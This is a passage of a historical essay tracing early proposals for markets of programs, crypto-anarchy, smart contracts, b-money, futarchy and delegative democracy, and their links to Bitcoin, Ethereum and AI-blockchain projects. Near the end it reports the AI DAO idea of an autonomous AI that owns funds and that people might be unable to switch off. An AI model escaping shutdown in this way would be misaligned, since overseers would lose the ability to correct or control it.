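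The proposed market was mainly for programs, with people as their owners, authors and customers. It did not require AI, though Miller and Drexler expected it to speed AI up by paying people to turn their knowledge into services. They thought the market as a whole would be intelligent in the way human society is, because it could achieve a wide range of goals for the individuals in it. It would have no goals of its own, unlike Webmind, whose developers were to define its "happiness" centrally. Customers would supply the goals, and their spending would make the market serve human purposes. However, Miller and Drexler also expected programs to hire people once they could judge the results. Those programs would be customers too, so human spending would steer the market less as programs grew richer. Miller later applied some of these ideas to the risks of AGI.

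### May's untraceable traders

Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, had a political aim. When he posted his manifesto in 1992, he noted that he had written it in mid-1988, handed it out at a cryptography conference that year and read it aloud in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group who hoped to protect privacy and liberty with cryptography. In *Cyphernomicon*, he adds that he imitated the *Communist Manifesto* for ironic reasons.

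May's *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* predicts anonymous trade, which requires hiding who sent a message to whom as well as its contents. Encryption hides only the contents, so the message also has to pass through a series of relays. The sender adds a layer of encryption for each relay, and each relay's operator removes one layer, mixes the message with others and sends it on. One honest operator is enough to hide the link between sender and recipient, although an eavesdropper who watches the same two people for long enough may still work out that they are in contact.

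May concluded that governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate trade because they could not see it. He admitted that many of their objections would be valid, since people would also trade national secrets and stolen material, and there might be "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". He replied that this would not stop crypto-anarchy from spreading, but that forecast gives no reason to welcome the result.

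The manifesto is about people and does not mention AI. It leaves open what happens when an anonymous seller takes the money and disappears. May expected reputations to matter more than credit ratings do. Concern for reputation would restrain a seller who hopes for more business, but not one who plans to stop trading after a single large fraud.

### Szabo's vending machine

Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist, wanted the contract itself to prevent such a fraud. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". The best-known example, from Szabo's longer 1996 essay, also called *Smart Contracts*, is a vending machine. It takes a coin and hands over the product and the change, so neither side has to trust the other or go to court. The machine is secure as long as the cash inside is worth less than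 it costs to break in. If a thief would need $80 worth of tools, time and risk, the machine is safe with $50 inside, but not if the owner leaves it for a month and it fills up to $300.

Szabo wanted to build contracts into other valuable property in the same way, so that breaking a contract would cost the violator more than they gained. He called this "proactive" security, as opposed to the "reactive" security of courts and police, who act after a breach. He thought good design could reduce the need for reactive security but not eliminate it.

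Szabo's main example in 1994 was a car bought on credit. The car starts only for a driver whose key passes a cryptographic check. If the buyer stops paying, the software transfers control of the keys to the bank, and after the last payment it permanently removes the bank's claim. Szabo noted that the software would need exceptions, since it would be "rude" to disable the car at 75 miles an hour. This need is a serious weakness, because the software can handle only exceptions that a programmer thought of in advance. A judge can also recognise one that nobody foresaw, such as a payment that went missing because the bank's own computer failed.

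Szabo also warned of "smart fine print", meaning things the software does without one party's knowledge. He cited the tills already used in shops, because customers could not tell whether a till linked their names to their purchases.

In his essays, Szabo kept intermediaries and arbitrators and tried to limit the damage they could do, although *Smart contracts*, a glossary entry in the journal Internet Policy Review, describes his aim as removing the need for trust. One of his tools was secret sharing, which splits a key into N parts so that any M of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. If a borrower, a bank and an arbitrator each hold one of three parts and any two parts rebuild the key, two of them must agree before the collateral can be seized.

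Szabo meant smart contracts for people and companies. "No use of artificial intelligence is implied", he wrote, and "smart" meant only that these contracts could do more than paper ones. He did, however, assume that people would use software agents to carry out their side of a deal. In *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1997) broadened the argument and presented contracts as the blueprint for computer security in general.

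### Wei Dai's b-money

Szabo's digital payments still relied on a bank to stop anyone spending the same coin twice. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, tried to do without one. He sent his proposal to the cypherpunks' mailing list in November 1998, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *B-money*. In *b-money*, Dai (1998) said that he was fascinated by May's crypto-anarchy but that nobody knew, even in theory, how a community based on it could work. It would need money and a way to enforce contracts, both of which governments had traditionally provided.

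In his first version, every participant keeps a complete list of how much money belongs to each pseudonym, which is a public key. The system works through public announcements.

Under Dai's proposal, anyone can create money by announcing the solution to a previously unsolved computing problem. The solution must have no other use, and it must be easy to tell how much computing it took. In his example, the problem takes 100 hours on the most economical computer. If 100 hours of that computer's time cost as much as three standard baskets of goods, everyone adds 3 units to the solver's account.

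To pay Bob, Alice signs and announces the message "I give X units of money to", followed by Bob's key. Everyone then moves X units from her account to his, or ignores the message if she has too little money.

In Dai's sample contract, A will send B the solution to a problem, B will pay 100 units for it, and C will arbitrate. Each names the most they could owe for breaking the contract: 1,000 units for A, 200 for B and 500 for C. Once all three have signed, everyone moves these 1,700 units into a special account. If the deal goes well, the three sign a statement that it has ended, and everyone returns the deposits.

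*Enforcing a contract.* If A and B cannot agree even with C's help, each party announces the penalties he thinks are right and gives his evidence. Every participant then decides who is right and changes his own list accordingly.

Dai's enforcement step has no rule for reaching agreement. Each participant has a copy of the records and makes his own judgment, whereas a court would issue one judgment for everyone. Suppose 60% of the participants fine A 1,000 units and the rest fine him nothing. A's balance is then 1,000 units higher in some copies than in others, and whether he can buy something depends on which copy the seller holds, a situation later called a fork in the currency.

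Payments can cause the same trouble. If Alice has 5 units and announces two payments at once, one giving all 5 to Bob and the other giving all 5 to Carol, people who hear the messages in different orders will credit different accounts. Dai avoided this by assuming a channel that reaches everyone simultaneously and that no one can jam, but he admitted that this assumption made this version impractical.

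In his second version, a smaller group of participants, called servers, keeps the accounts. The payer and the recipient ask a random selection of servers whether they have processed the payment. Each server must deposit money that it can lose for misconduct, and must regularly publish its records. Users check that their own balances are correct and that the total of all balances does not exceed all the money ever created. Dai said that even if all the servers conspired, they could not permanently expand the money supply at no cost.

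That guarantee covers inflation, but a short history, *B-money*, points out that servers could also work together to block payments, spend money twice or possibly steal it. The published records would help to expose a theft, but Dai did not say who would judge the evidence and impose the fine. The servers could hardly judge it fairly if most of them were guilty. Users might have moved to new servers, which could copy the published records, but the users would have had to agree on which servers to join.

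An appendix deals with another problem. To decide how much money a solution is worth, everyone has to know what computing costs, and that changes quickly and often secretly. Dai therefore suggested an auction:

1. The account keepers try to agree on how much money to create in the next period, say 100 units.
2. Bidders name an amount and a problem they will solve for it. One bidder offers 500 MIPS-years of work for 100 units, and another offers 300. (A MIPS-year is a year's work by a machine that carries out a million instructions per second.)
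3. The bidders solve their problems and announce the solutions.
4. The keepers accept the bidder who did the most work per unit. Here that is the first, with 5 MIPS-years per unit against 3.

The auction determines the price of computing, so nobody has to know it in advance. The keepers still have to agree on how much new money to create, as a central bank's committee does, and Dai provided no vote or other procedure to use if they could not agree.

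Wei Dai described the users of b-money as "untraceable pseudonymous entities". He meant it for people, as a contribution to crypto-anarchy, but the protocol identifies users only by their keys, so a program that held a key could have used it equally well. Bitcoin's inventor later cited the proposal.

### Hanson's futarchy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepted government in principle, but he thought that democracies often adopt policies that well-informed people know to be bad, and that betting markets gather information better than voters and committees do. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) reports that orange-juice futures improved on the US government's weather forecasts, and that betting markets beat both opinion polls on elections and Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Most traders in the election markets were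 biased towards their own candidates, but the prices were still good, apparently because a minority of active traders, who made offers to the others, committed only a sixth as many errors and invested twice as much. Hanson acknowledged that no study had compared such markets directly with academic experts.

In futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson called "GDP+". It might start from the size of the economy and add things such as health, leisure and the environment, as Hanson suggests in *Futarchy*. When a betting market clearly estimates that a policy would raise this measure, the policy becomes law.

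Suppose that the measure runs from 0 to 1 and that officials will calculate it ten years from now. Traders can buy and sell a contract that pays the final figure in dollars, so a result of 0.66 pays $0.66. There are two markets for it. Trades in one count only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the other count only if it rejects the policy. The contract trades at 0.62 in the "adopted" market and at 0.58 in the "rejected" market. The policy therefore becomes law, and the traders end up as follows:

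| Trade | Welfare turns out at 0.66 | Welfare turns out at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought at 0.62 in the "adopted" market | gains 0.04 | loses 0.07 |
| Sold at 0.62 in the "adopted" market | loses 0.04 | gains 0.07 |
| Bought or sold at 0.58 in the "rejected" market | cancelled, money returned | cancelled, money returned |

People gain money and influence by judging policies well and lose both by misjudging them. But only the price for the course the government takes can be checked against a result, so if the policy is adopted, nobody learns whether 0.58 was the right price for not adopting it. The rule also gives little reward to a trader who knows that the policy is harmful. If he sells until the "adopted" price falls below 0.58, the government drops the policy and his bets in that market are cancelled.

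Many critics worry that the rich could buy laws by pushing up a price. Hanson answered with the example of a city considering several stadiums. If every promoter bids up the estimate for his own stadium, speculators who know how profitable such stadiums are on average can make money by selling until the average is right again. A promoter can then only reveal or hide what he privately knows about his stadium. This is a good answer if the speculators have plenty of money and low costs. It is less convincing for an obscure regulation that matters a great deal to one company and hardly anyone else has studied, though Hanson thought a market with power over policy would always attract enough traders.

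Robin Hanson argued for trials of futarchy, without claiming to have shown that it would work. He compared himself to an engineer, who will pursue an idea with a 5% chance of success if success would pay thirty times the cost of trying, because the expected return is then one and a half times the cost. Others have since run some trials. The voters, legislators and speculators in his proposal were all people.

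### Do the prices show what a policy causes?

The main technical objection to futarchy is that its prices may not predict the effects of adopting a policy. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, distinguishes what we should expect if we *see* that something has happened from what we should expect if we *make* it happen. A government needs to know what to expect if it makes something happen, which is not what a conditional bet is about.

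The prices in the example could arise even if the policy does harm. Suppose that without the policy, welfare will be 0.66 if the economy is strong and 0.56 if it is weak, and that both are equally likely. The policy lowers welfare by 0.02 in either case. Suppose also that ministers make the final decision after seeing economic figures that traders have not seen, and that they feel able to afford the policy 80% of the time in a strong economy but only 20% of the time in a weak one. A trader who hears that they adopted it should then think that the economy is probably strong. The correct prices are

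adopted: 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.56 − 0.02 = 0.62

rejected: 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.58.

The market favours the policy by 0.04, although the policy reduces welfare by 0.02. The traders have nonetheless correctly predicted what will accompany the policy.

Hanson discussed this problem, which he calls "decision selection bias", in a talk in October 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, he agrees that it distorts prices, but only when new information appears after traders set a price and somebody then uses that information to decide. To prevent this, he proposes announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends letting the market price determine the decision directly. The ministers in the example would then be unable to act on their private figures.

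Dynomight has a harder case, with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are cancelled. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the flip takes place immediately, and an equal chance that everyone learns whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

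A is the better choice until then, but B will have the higher price. If B turns out to be the tails kind, nobody flips it and the people who bet on it get their money back. They lose only if the flip comes before the news. Since the flip and the news are equally likely to come first, the chance of heads, given that B is the coin flipped, is

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

B therefore trades at about 74 cents and A at 60, and if the flip comes first, the market chooses the worse coin. Because the decision follows the price, that remedy alone is not enough. Hanson accepts that the price is badly biased. He would hold a separate market just before each moment when the decision might be made, with A, B and waiting as the options. The possibility of later news would then raise the value of waiting instead of the value of B.

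He has also suggested rejecting about 5% of successful proposals at random, because a random decision cannot depend on hidden information. He notes that this would correct only the estimate for rejection, and the estimate for adoption could still be biased. A reader of the post asked whether the bets would have to depend on a *random* rejection, which seems right, since otherwise they would mix random rejections with ordinary ones.

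Hanson's reply works if the decision is made from the market price at a known moment and the market already has all the relevant information. Under those conditions, the price should not have this bias. A government would find them hard to meet. A minister who can delay a law, or a court that can strike it down, may act on information that appears after the bets, and traders will allow for this in their prices. To avoid the bias, a country would have to limit such vetoes, which many people would consider its best protection against a market that had gone wrong.

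### Ford's delegated votes

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, was also trying to improve democracy. In *Delegative Democracy Revisited*, Ford (2014) recalls that he drafted the idea of delegative democracy, now usually called "liquid democracy", in 2002 but never finished the paper or tried to publish it. He liked direct democracy, in which citizens decide each question themselves, but thought it did not readily scale beyond small communities because most people lack the time to study every question.

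Under his scheme, members can vote on a question themselves or lend their vote to anyone they trust. They can choose different delegates for different kinds of question, as the research group MEDLab explains. Suppose that 20 members of a 100-member club vote in person, including Ana and Ben. Sixty of the others lend their votes to Ana, and the remaining 20 lend theirs to Ben. Ana then casts 61 votes, Ben casts 21, and the other 18 voters cast one each. Everyone's vote counts, even if they know nothing about the subject, but Ana's 61 votes let her decide the question alone without having stood for any office.

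Ford later found that others had proposed similar ideas before him. In 1884 Lewis Carroll proposed that parliamentary candidates be allowed to pass their surplus votes to one another, and in 1969 James C. Miller suggested electronic proxy voting. In *Delegative Voting*, Ford (2002) also adapted the idea to ordinary elections, in which voters would mark the same ballot papers as before.

In a blog post called *Delegative Democracy*, Badr points out that an employer could press his staff to hand over their votes. Badr proposes letting people appear to delegate to one person while their vote secretly goes to another. This would protect the staff, but Ana could no longer be sure how many of her 61 votes she really had.

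Delegative democracy was designed for people and depends on knowing who they are. If each member has one vote, somebody must make sure that nobody joins twice. Dai's pseudonyms make this impossible, because one person can generate a thousand keys in a moment and join under each of them, which is known as a Sybil attack. Szabo described a cryptographic credential that would show that the holder of a key is a person without revealing which one, but whoever issued the credentials would control who could vote. A community of untraceable members therefore has to trust such an issuer or allocate votes by something other than headcount, such as money or computing power.

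### Courts, states and the people who write the code

May and Dai expected cryptography to put people beyond the reach of government. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig challenged this view in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He argued that software and hardware regulate what people do online much as laws do, and that what they allow depends on the people who design them rather than on the nature of the internet. These designers usually work for companies that governments can locate and penalise. Governments can tell them what to build, and so may not need to break anybody's encryption. A US law of 1994, for instance, required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could tap them.

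An older objection is that courts and police still control the physical world, and Szabo's essay supports it. He discussed the "rubber hose attack", in which someone forces a computer's owner to reveal the keys. He suggested splitting the keys among several physical sites, which helps only if the attacker cannot reach enough of them. Lessig's argument applies to Miller and Drexler's market. To protect software from theft, they wanted to run it in sealed boxes that would erase their contents if anyone tampered with them. Every box would contain the manufacturer's private key, so a government could order the manufacturer to hand it over. May's manifesto also relies on tamper-proof boxes.

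The cypherpunks replied that states would be unable to keep up. In a 1992 exchange preserved in a prediction archive at Elon University, an interviewer suggested that the tax authorities would meet every new disguise with a new method of surveillance. May dismissed the idea, saying, "Encryption always wins." In a 1996 essay, he argued that digital signatures, anonymous relays and similar tools had already made much of the vision achievable, although he also thought that the authorities were in pursuit.

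Dai wrote that the threat of violence is useless in a crypto-anarchy because nobody can connect the participants with their real names or locations. Szabo hoped that largely self-enforcing contracts would make traders less dependent on any single country's courts, and that private organisations might one day offer competing systems of law. He accepted that some risks would be too great for this arrangement, such as a nuclear plant that no insurer would cover, and said the private organisations should forbid them.

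Lessig conceded part of the case, since he thought governments would find open-source software harder to control. If no company owns a program and users can remove any feature they dislike, an order to the manufacturer achieves little. PGP and the kind of system Dai had in mind came close to fitting this description.

The cypherpunks' answer is strongest for trade in information. In Dai's sample contract, the goods are the solution to a problem, which A can send to B remotely. May promised a market for whatever "can be put into words and pictures". But a house, a car or a processor has a physical location, as does its owner, so the state can find them. Even someone who earns b-money in complete secrecy must buy food from a shop that the state can inspect and tax.

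Hanson and Ford did not need such an answer, because they wanted existing governments and organisations to adopt their rules. But this made Hanson dependent on the law. In 2000 most countries still treated the real-money markets he needed as illegal gambling, so he could not have run even a small public trial without a regulator's permission.

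## What connects the early proposals to blockchain

Bitcoin appeared ten years after b-money, and few of the writers discussed so far helped to build Bitcoin or Ethereum. Citations and shared personnel are much better evidence than resemblance that one design came from another, because people often invent the same thing independently. In 1991 Josh Benaloh and Michael de Mare proposed grouping dated documents into blocks and linking the blocks by hashes. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta developed much the same structure in papers of 1991 to 1997. Bitcoin's inventor used this structure and cited Haber and Stornetta, presumably without having heard of Benaloh and de Mare.

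### What b-money lacked

Dai had no workable way to decide which of two payments came first, for example when Alice sends the same 5 coins to both Bob and Carol.

A bank can stop people from spending the same coin twice by keeping the only list of payments. In *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto objects that the whole currency then depends on the company that runs the bank. Without a bank, the recipient of a coin can be sure that nobody has already spent it only by knowing about every payment, so all payments have to be public, a point for which Nakamoto cites b-money. The participants must then agree on a single order of payments.

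Participants can settle a question by vote only if they know who is entitled to vote. Nakamoto considered giving one vote to each internet address but rejected the idea, because anyone able to obtain many addresses would have many votes, which is a Sybil attack. Bitcoin instead gives participants influence in proportion to the computing work they do, which they can't increase by inventing identities.

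### Proof of work and the longest chain

The competing computers, called miners, agree on the order of payments as follows:

1. Each miner collects the payments it has heard of into a block and leaves out any that would spend the same coins twice. One miner may include Alice's payment to Bob, and another her payment to Carol.
2. The miner adds the digest of the previous block and an arbitrary number, the nonce, and calculates the hash of the result. The block is valid only if this digest, read as a number, is below a certain target. Nobody can predict the digest, so the miner has to try one nonce after another.
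3. The first miner to succeed publishes the block. The others need only one hash to check the work, and they also check the payments.
4. They accept the block by starting to build the next one on top of it. There is no separate ballot.
5. If two miners succeed at almost the same time, two versions of the record exist for a while. Each miner works on the version it received first and keeps the other in reserve. When somebody extends one of them, everyone switches to the longer chain, meaning the one with the most work in it. If that chain contains the payment to Bob, the payment to Carol is void.

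If a valid digest must start with 20 zero bits, a miner needs about 2<sup>20</sup> tries on average (roughly a million). Each additional zero bit doubles that number. The Ethereum white paper (2014) put Bitcoin's average at the time at about 2<sup>69</sup> tries. The Bitcoin network adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that a block takes ten minutes on average, however many machines take part.

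A payment becomes safer as miners add blocks after it, but it never becomes completely final. Suppose that Alice pays Bob, receives the goods, and has meanwhile been building a secret chain in which the same coins go back to her. Let *q* be her chance of finding the next block and *p* = 1 − *q* the chance that the honest miners find it. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the probability that she ever makes up a deficit of *z* blocks is

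(*q*/*p*)<sup>*z*</sup>.

With a tenth of the computing power, her chance is 1 in 9 from one block behind and about 1 in 530,000 from six behind. But she has been working while Bob waited, so she probably isn't a full six blocks behind. Nakamoto allows for this by treating her progress as a Poisson variable with mean λ = *zq*/*p*, which gives a probability of success of

1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0…*z*</sub> (λ<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/*k*!) × (1 − (*q*/*p*)<sup>*z*−*k*</sup>).

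For six blocks this comes to about 1 in 4,100. To push the risk below 1 in 1,000, Bob has to wait much longer against a stronger attacker:

| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks to wait | Time at ten minutes a block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 45% | 340 | about 57 hours |

If an attacker has half the computing power or more, the recipient of a payment can never wait long enough to be sure it won't be reversed. Nakamoto points out that even this attacker could not take other people's coins or create money from nothing, because honest participants would reject blocks that did either. But she could keep leaving somebody's payments out of her blocks, much as a majority of Dai's servers could have done.

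Nakamoto also gave miners a reason to be honest, since whoever creates a block receives new coins. An attacker with a majority of the computing power ought to earn more by collecting these coins than by cheating and ruining the currency's value. This incentive would probably deter a thief, but not someone who wanted to destroy the currency.

Before Bitcoin, Dai had proposed creating money through computational work. The decisive difference is that Bitcoin also uses this work to put payments in order. It does not need Dai's auctions, because its software fixes the number of new coins per block and adjusts the difficulty of the work.

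### What the founding documents cite

Nakamoto's reference list has eight entries. Four are about dating digital documents, and three of those are by Haber, Stornetta or both, in one case with Dave Bayer. The others are b-money, Adam Back's Hashcash (a proof-of-work scheme against junk email), a paper by Ralph Merkle on cryptographic protocols, and a probability textbook. Nakamoto does not cite May, Szabo, Hanson or anyone who wrote about a global brain. The list fits the view in *Bitcoin's Academic Pedigree* (Narayanan and Clark, 2017) that cryptocurrency was built from forgotten ideas in the research literature.

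Even the citation of b-money does not establish that it influenced Bitcoin's design. Dai has said that Nakamoto worked out the idea independently and learned of b-money only afterwards. Back noticed the similarity and told Nakamoto about b-money before the paper came out. The citation therefore acknowledges a predecessor that may have contributed little or nothing to the design.

Ethereum's white paper describes b-money as the first proposal to create money through computing puzzles and decentralised consensus, but fairly criticises it as "scant on details" about how the consensus would work. Its reading list of 21 items includes b-money and an essay by Szabo on registering land titles in a shared database. The list also has an entry called "Smart contracts", but in the PDF version it links to a Bitcoin Wiki page instead of Szabo's essay on that subject. The main text suggests futarchy as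 a way to govern decentralised organisations and "liquid democracy" as a way for their members to delegate votes.

Ethereum's authors probably added some of this history later, as they learned more about their predecessors. Ethereum's *[German] White Paper*, an undated and partly translated copy of what appears to be an earlier version, has neither b-money nor Szabo in its reading list. Most of the entries concern Bitcoin, add-ons to Bitcoin, and data structures. In HackerNoon's *A Prehistory of the Ethereum Protocol*, Buterin traces Ethereum to October 2013, when he suggested that the team behind Mastercoin, one of those add-ons, should support more types of contract without adding a separate feature for each. Ethereum therefore developed directly from Bitcoin.

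In *Ethereum*, the platform's technical specification, Wood credits Szabo and Mark Miller with early work on smart contracts in 1997. He adds that nobody had proposed a specific system to implement them. This is slightly unfair to Dai, whose sample contract included deposits, an arbitrator and penalties, though it needed a communication channel that did not exist. Ethereum also named units of its currency after its predecessors. One ether is 1,000 finneys, a million szabos or 10<sup>18</sup> wei. The names are a tribute and don't show who borrowed ideas from whom.

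| Early proposal | Bitcoin's references | Ethereum's white paper | Best evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's b-money | First of eight | In the history and the reading list | Citation, though Nakamoto apparently found it late |
| Szabo's smart contracts | Absent | Uses the term; lists his essay on land titles | Citation, most directly by Wood |
| Hanson's futarchy | Absent | Names it in the text | Named as a method of governance |
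| Ford's delegated votes | Absent | Names "liquid democracy"; Ford is not in the reading list | The idea, but not Ford's paper |
| Miller and Drexler's market for programs | Absent | Not in the reading list | Same person: Miller |
| May's crypto-anarchy | Absent | Not in the reading list | Indirect: Dai began from May |
| Heylighen and Bollen's learning web | Absent | Not in the reading list | Resemblance alone |
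| Goertzel's Webmind | Absent | Not in the reading list | Same person: Goertzel |

Personal links are sometimes stronger than the citations. The unit "finney" honours Hal Finney, a cypherpunk who had built a system of reusable proofs of work that relied on trusted hardware. In January 2009 he received the first Bitcoin payment from Nakamoto. Miller later co-founded a blockchain company, Agoric, named after the approach he and Drexler had described in 1988. Both men had worked on the problem for years and adopted the new technology when it became available. This is good evidence of continuity, but it does not show that the early work was a cause of Bitcoin.

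### Goertzel's account of his own work

The case for continuity between the early AI proposals and blockchain depends largely on Ben Goertzel's own accounts. In 2017 he described Webmind as in essence "a DAO of AIs". In a Cointelegraph interview, *In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized*, he says he came to believe in decentralised AI between 1993 and 1995. He also recalls that he and his friends considered decentralised money in the 1990s and concluded that transactions would be too slow and expensive.

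His texts from the time support part of this. The essay on a "World Wide Brain" shows that by late 1996 or early 1997 he wanted to spread an AI over computers with many owners. A date two or three years earlier is plausible but rests on his memory. His reason for decentralisation has changed. In the interview he presents it as a safeguard against a monopoly on AGI, but in the essay his reason was the shortage of computing power. He also admits that he did not foresee how far a few companies would dominate the internet, which would explain why he saw less need for a safeguard in 1996.

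The comparison with a DAO is harder to defend. In the simplest DAO that Ethereum's white paper describes, one transaction registers a proposed change to the code, others record votes for it, and a final one makes the change once two thirds of the members agree. Webmind had many semi-independent parts, but they had no common fund and no vote on the changes its developers made to the program that ran them.

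Goertzel's 2001 article lists six goals for the first version of Webmind, which could accurately be described as a society of AIs. The program was to converse in simple English, learn people's preferences, exchange knowledge with other AI engines in a language called KNOW, write up its discoveries, adjust its own parameters, and predict economic and political data. None of these goals required payment or voting, and the designs of 1996 and 2001 had no shared ledger or tokens. The closest he came was to expect that companies would buy intelligence from AI servers and, in *Wild Computing*, that software agents would bid for components.

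The absence of a ledger from his designs is consistent with his story about money, because if he had rejected the idea, he would have had no reason to include it. But it leaves an interview given some thirty years later as the only evidence for the story. If the story is true, he judged the engineering reasonably well. Bitcoin payments did turn out slow, with a ten-minute wait for each block, but many people used them anyway.

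### SingularityNET, a market where programs pay each other

SingularityNET, whose design Goertzel and his colleagues published in 2017, is the clearest link between blockchain and the early proposals for AI on the internet. It is a marketplace where anyone can offer an AI program as a service. A registry on Ethereum lists the programs, customers pay in the project's own token, and smart contracts hold and release the payments. The programs run on their owners' computers or on rented servers because running them on the blockchain would be far too expensive.

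Goertzel's favourite example is a program that summarises documents. With invented prices, it works like this:

1. A user wants a summary of a long report. Several summarising programs offer to do it, and the user picks one by price and reputation, and commits 10 tokens.
2. The program finds a passage in Russian, which it can't read. It looks for a translating program and hires one for 2 tokens.
3. The translator returns the passage in English and receives its 2 tokens. No person has to approve this payment.
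4. The summariser delivers the summary and receives the 10 tokens, which leaves it 8 to cover its costs. Customers rate the programs they have used, and the ratings affect who gets the next job.

Almost every part of this has a precedent. Miller and Drexler's programs also hired each other, passed on their costs and relied on reputations. Humphrys' World-Wide-Mind combined AI programs from different people's servers. The earlier designs lacked money that could pass between mutually untrusted machines without a bank. SingularityNET took that from Ethereum, along with a token that could also serve as a vote, although its founders kept a large role in governing the project.

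The ledger solves only the problem of payment. It can prove that the summariser paid the translator 2 tokens, but not that the translation was good. Ratings are meant to show quality, but unless the system makes them hard to fake, a dishonest translator could open fifty accounts, hire itself from each one and give itself good ratings.

Goertzel hoped, as he had in 1996, that a larger intelligence would emerge from the exchanges between programs. But when one program buys a translation from another, the two are connected much more loosely than the parts of his early designs, where activation flowed constantly. Ethereum's white paper made a related point about using a blockchain to rent computing power from the public. It argued that such a market would suit jobs like SETI@home, but that tasks needing a lot of communication between processes would not run easily on a large cloud of scattered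 machines. Goertzel's team had reached a similar conclusion with Webmind when they kept most of it on one cluster. SingularityNET resembles Webmind in this respect too, as it has since invested $53 million in a modular supercomputer for AGI, according to Cointelegraph.

### AI DAOs

In SingularityNET, people own the programs. Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher who had moved into blockchain, went further in 2016 with his proposal for "AI DAOs", in which an AI would own property itself. In his simplest example, an AI artist generates a picture, registers it on a blockchain, sells it for cryptocurrency, and uses the money to pay for the computing it needs to make more pictures. It could also pay people to improve its code. If it earned more than it spent, it would accumulate money without having an owner.

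McConaghy described several ways to combine AI with a DAO. An AI could be at the centre of the DAO and make its decisions, or the smart contracts could form the centre while AI programs outside took part as members. In a third arrangement, which comes closest to the global brain, many simple agents would together behave intelligently. Who has control depends heavily on the arrangement. If AIs are only members, the human members can outvote them as long as people hold enough votes. An AI at the centre decides by itself, and blockchain makes it harder to stop because no company or bank can freeze its funds. McConaghy raised the concern that people might be unable to switch such a system off.

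The idea was circulating before he named it. Both versions of Ethereum's reading list include a 2013 post by the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik about StorJ, an imagined program that would earn bitcoins by storing people's files and spend them on renting its own servers. The earlier version of the white paper contained the question "Want to set up a full-scale Daemon or Skynet?" and the reply, presumably in jest, that this might take a few thousand interlocking contracts. Both names come from fiction about computer systems that escape human control. StorJ would have had to pay for its servers from its earnings, much as programs in Miller and Drexler's market had to pay rent for memory. Despite this resemblance, Garzik may well have arrived at the idea from Bitcoin alone.

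McConaghy co-founded Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data. Goertzel's project, SingularityNET, later merged its token with those of Ocean and a third project, Fetch.ai.

### The rival history in *Plurality*

A history based on the cypherpunks makes blockchain a product of distrust in government. Plurality's *The Lost Dao*, a chapter of a book led by the economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, tells a different story, in which public money started the work and its withdrawal left the gap that blockchain tries to fill. (*Dao* is Chinese for "way".)

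This history begins with J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who ran the computing office of the US defence research agency ARPA in the early 1960s. He funded projects at five universities and hoped they would form an "Intergalactic Computer Network", which would also be a model for governing together. His successors built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Paul Baran had argued in 1964 that a network with many centres could use cheap, unreliable parts and still survive an attack, because it would route messages around the damage. The universities set technical standards by circulating "requests for comments", without orders from a company or ministry.

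Licklider and Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", thought the network needed more than a way to carry messages. Nelson's design, Xanadu, included secure identities, payments and controlled sharing of information. In 1980 Licklider warned that without public involvement, a few corporations might dominate computing, and he predicted surveillance and widespread misinformation. By then ARPA had turned towards weapons research, and Weyl, Tang and their co-authors argue that private companies supplied the missing functions. Google and Facebook provided identity, PayPal and Stripe handled payments, and Amazon and Microsoft rented out storage and computing. In this account, Bitcoin inspired a wave of attempts to supply some of the missing functions, though libertarian politics and financial speculation shaped many of them. The chapter lists Wikipedia, open-source software and Taiwan's experiments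 in digital democracy among the other projects that followed from these early ideas.

This is a convincing history of the problem, since an internet with a built-in, widely accepted way to pay would have left less for Bitcoin to do. But there is little evidence that Licklider or Nelson influenced Bitcoin's design, because neither appears in Nakamoto's references or Ethereum's reading list. The chapter also gives a good example of independent invention. Around 2005, the Japanese researcher Ken Suzuki proposed writing laws in a language that both people and machines could read, so that computers could carry them out automatically. He also designed a form of democracy in which people could divide and delegate their votes. He did this largely apart from the American developments, years before Ethereum.

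The two histories suggest different remedies. May and Dai wanted people to escape public authority. Weyl and Tang argue that public authorities withdrew too early, and that governments, universities and civic groups should help build what is missing. A blockchain project can draw on either history, but its choice affects whether it should see a regulator as an enemy or a partner.

### What the blockchain projects left out

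Goertzel wanted to join the world's computers because together they could do more than any one of them could alone. The original blockchains give up this advantage. In Bitcoin and the Ethereum of 2014, every full participant processes every transaction, so adding a thousand computers makes the record harder to corrupt but doesn't process transactions any faster. Ethereum's white paper acknowledged the problem. It estimated that if Bitcoin handled 2,000 payments a second, as Visa did, its record would grow by about 8 terabytes a year. If records grew large enough, only a few big businesses might be able to keep full copies. Later designs have divided some of the work among the participating computers.

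Heylighen and Bollen proposed a web that would learn from its users. A blockchain stores what its users have agreed on, but Nakamoto's rules give it no way to connect related ideas or improve with use. The part of the global brain proposal that dealt with thinking therefore had almost no influence on blockchain, and AI projects such as SingularityNET had to supply that part themselves.

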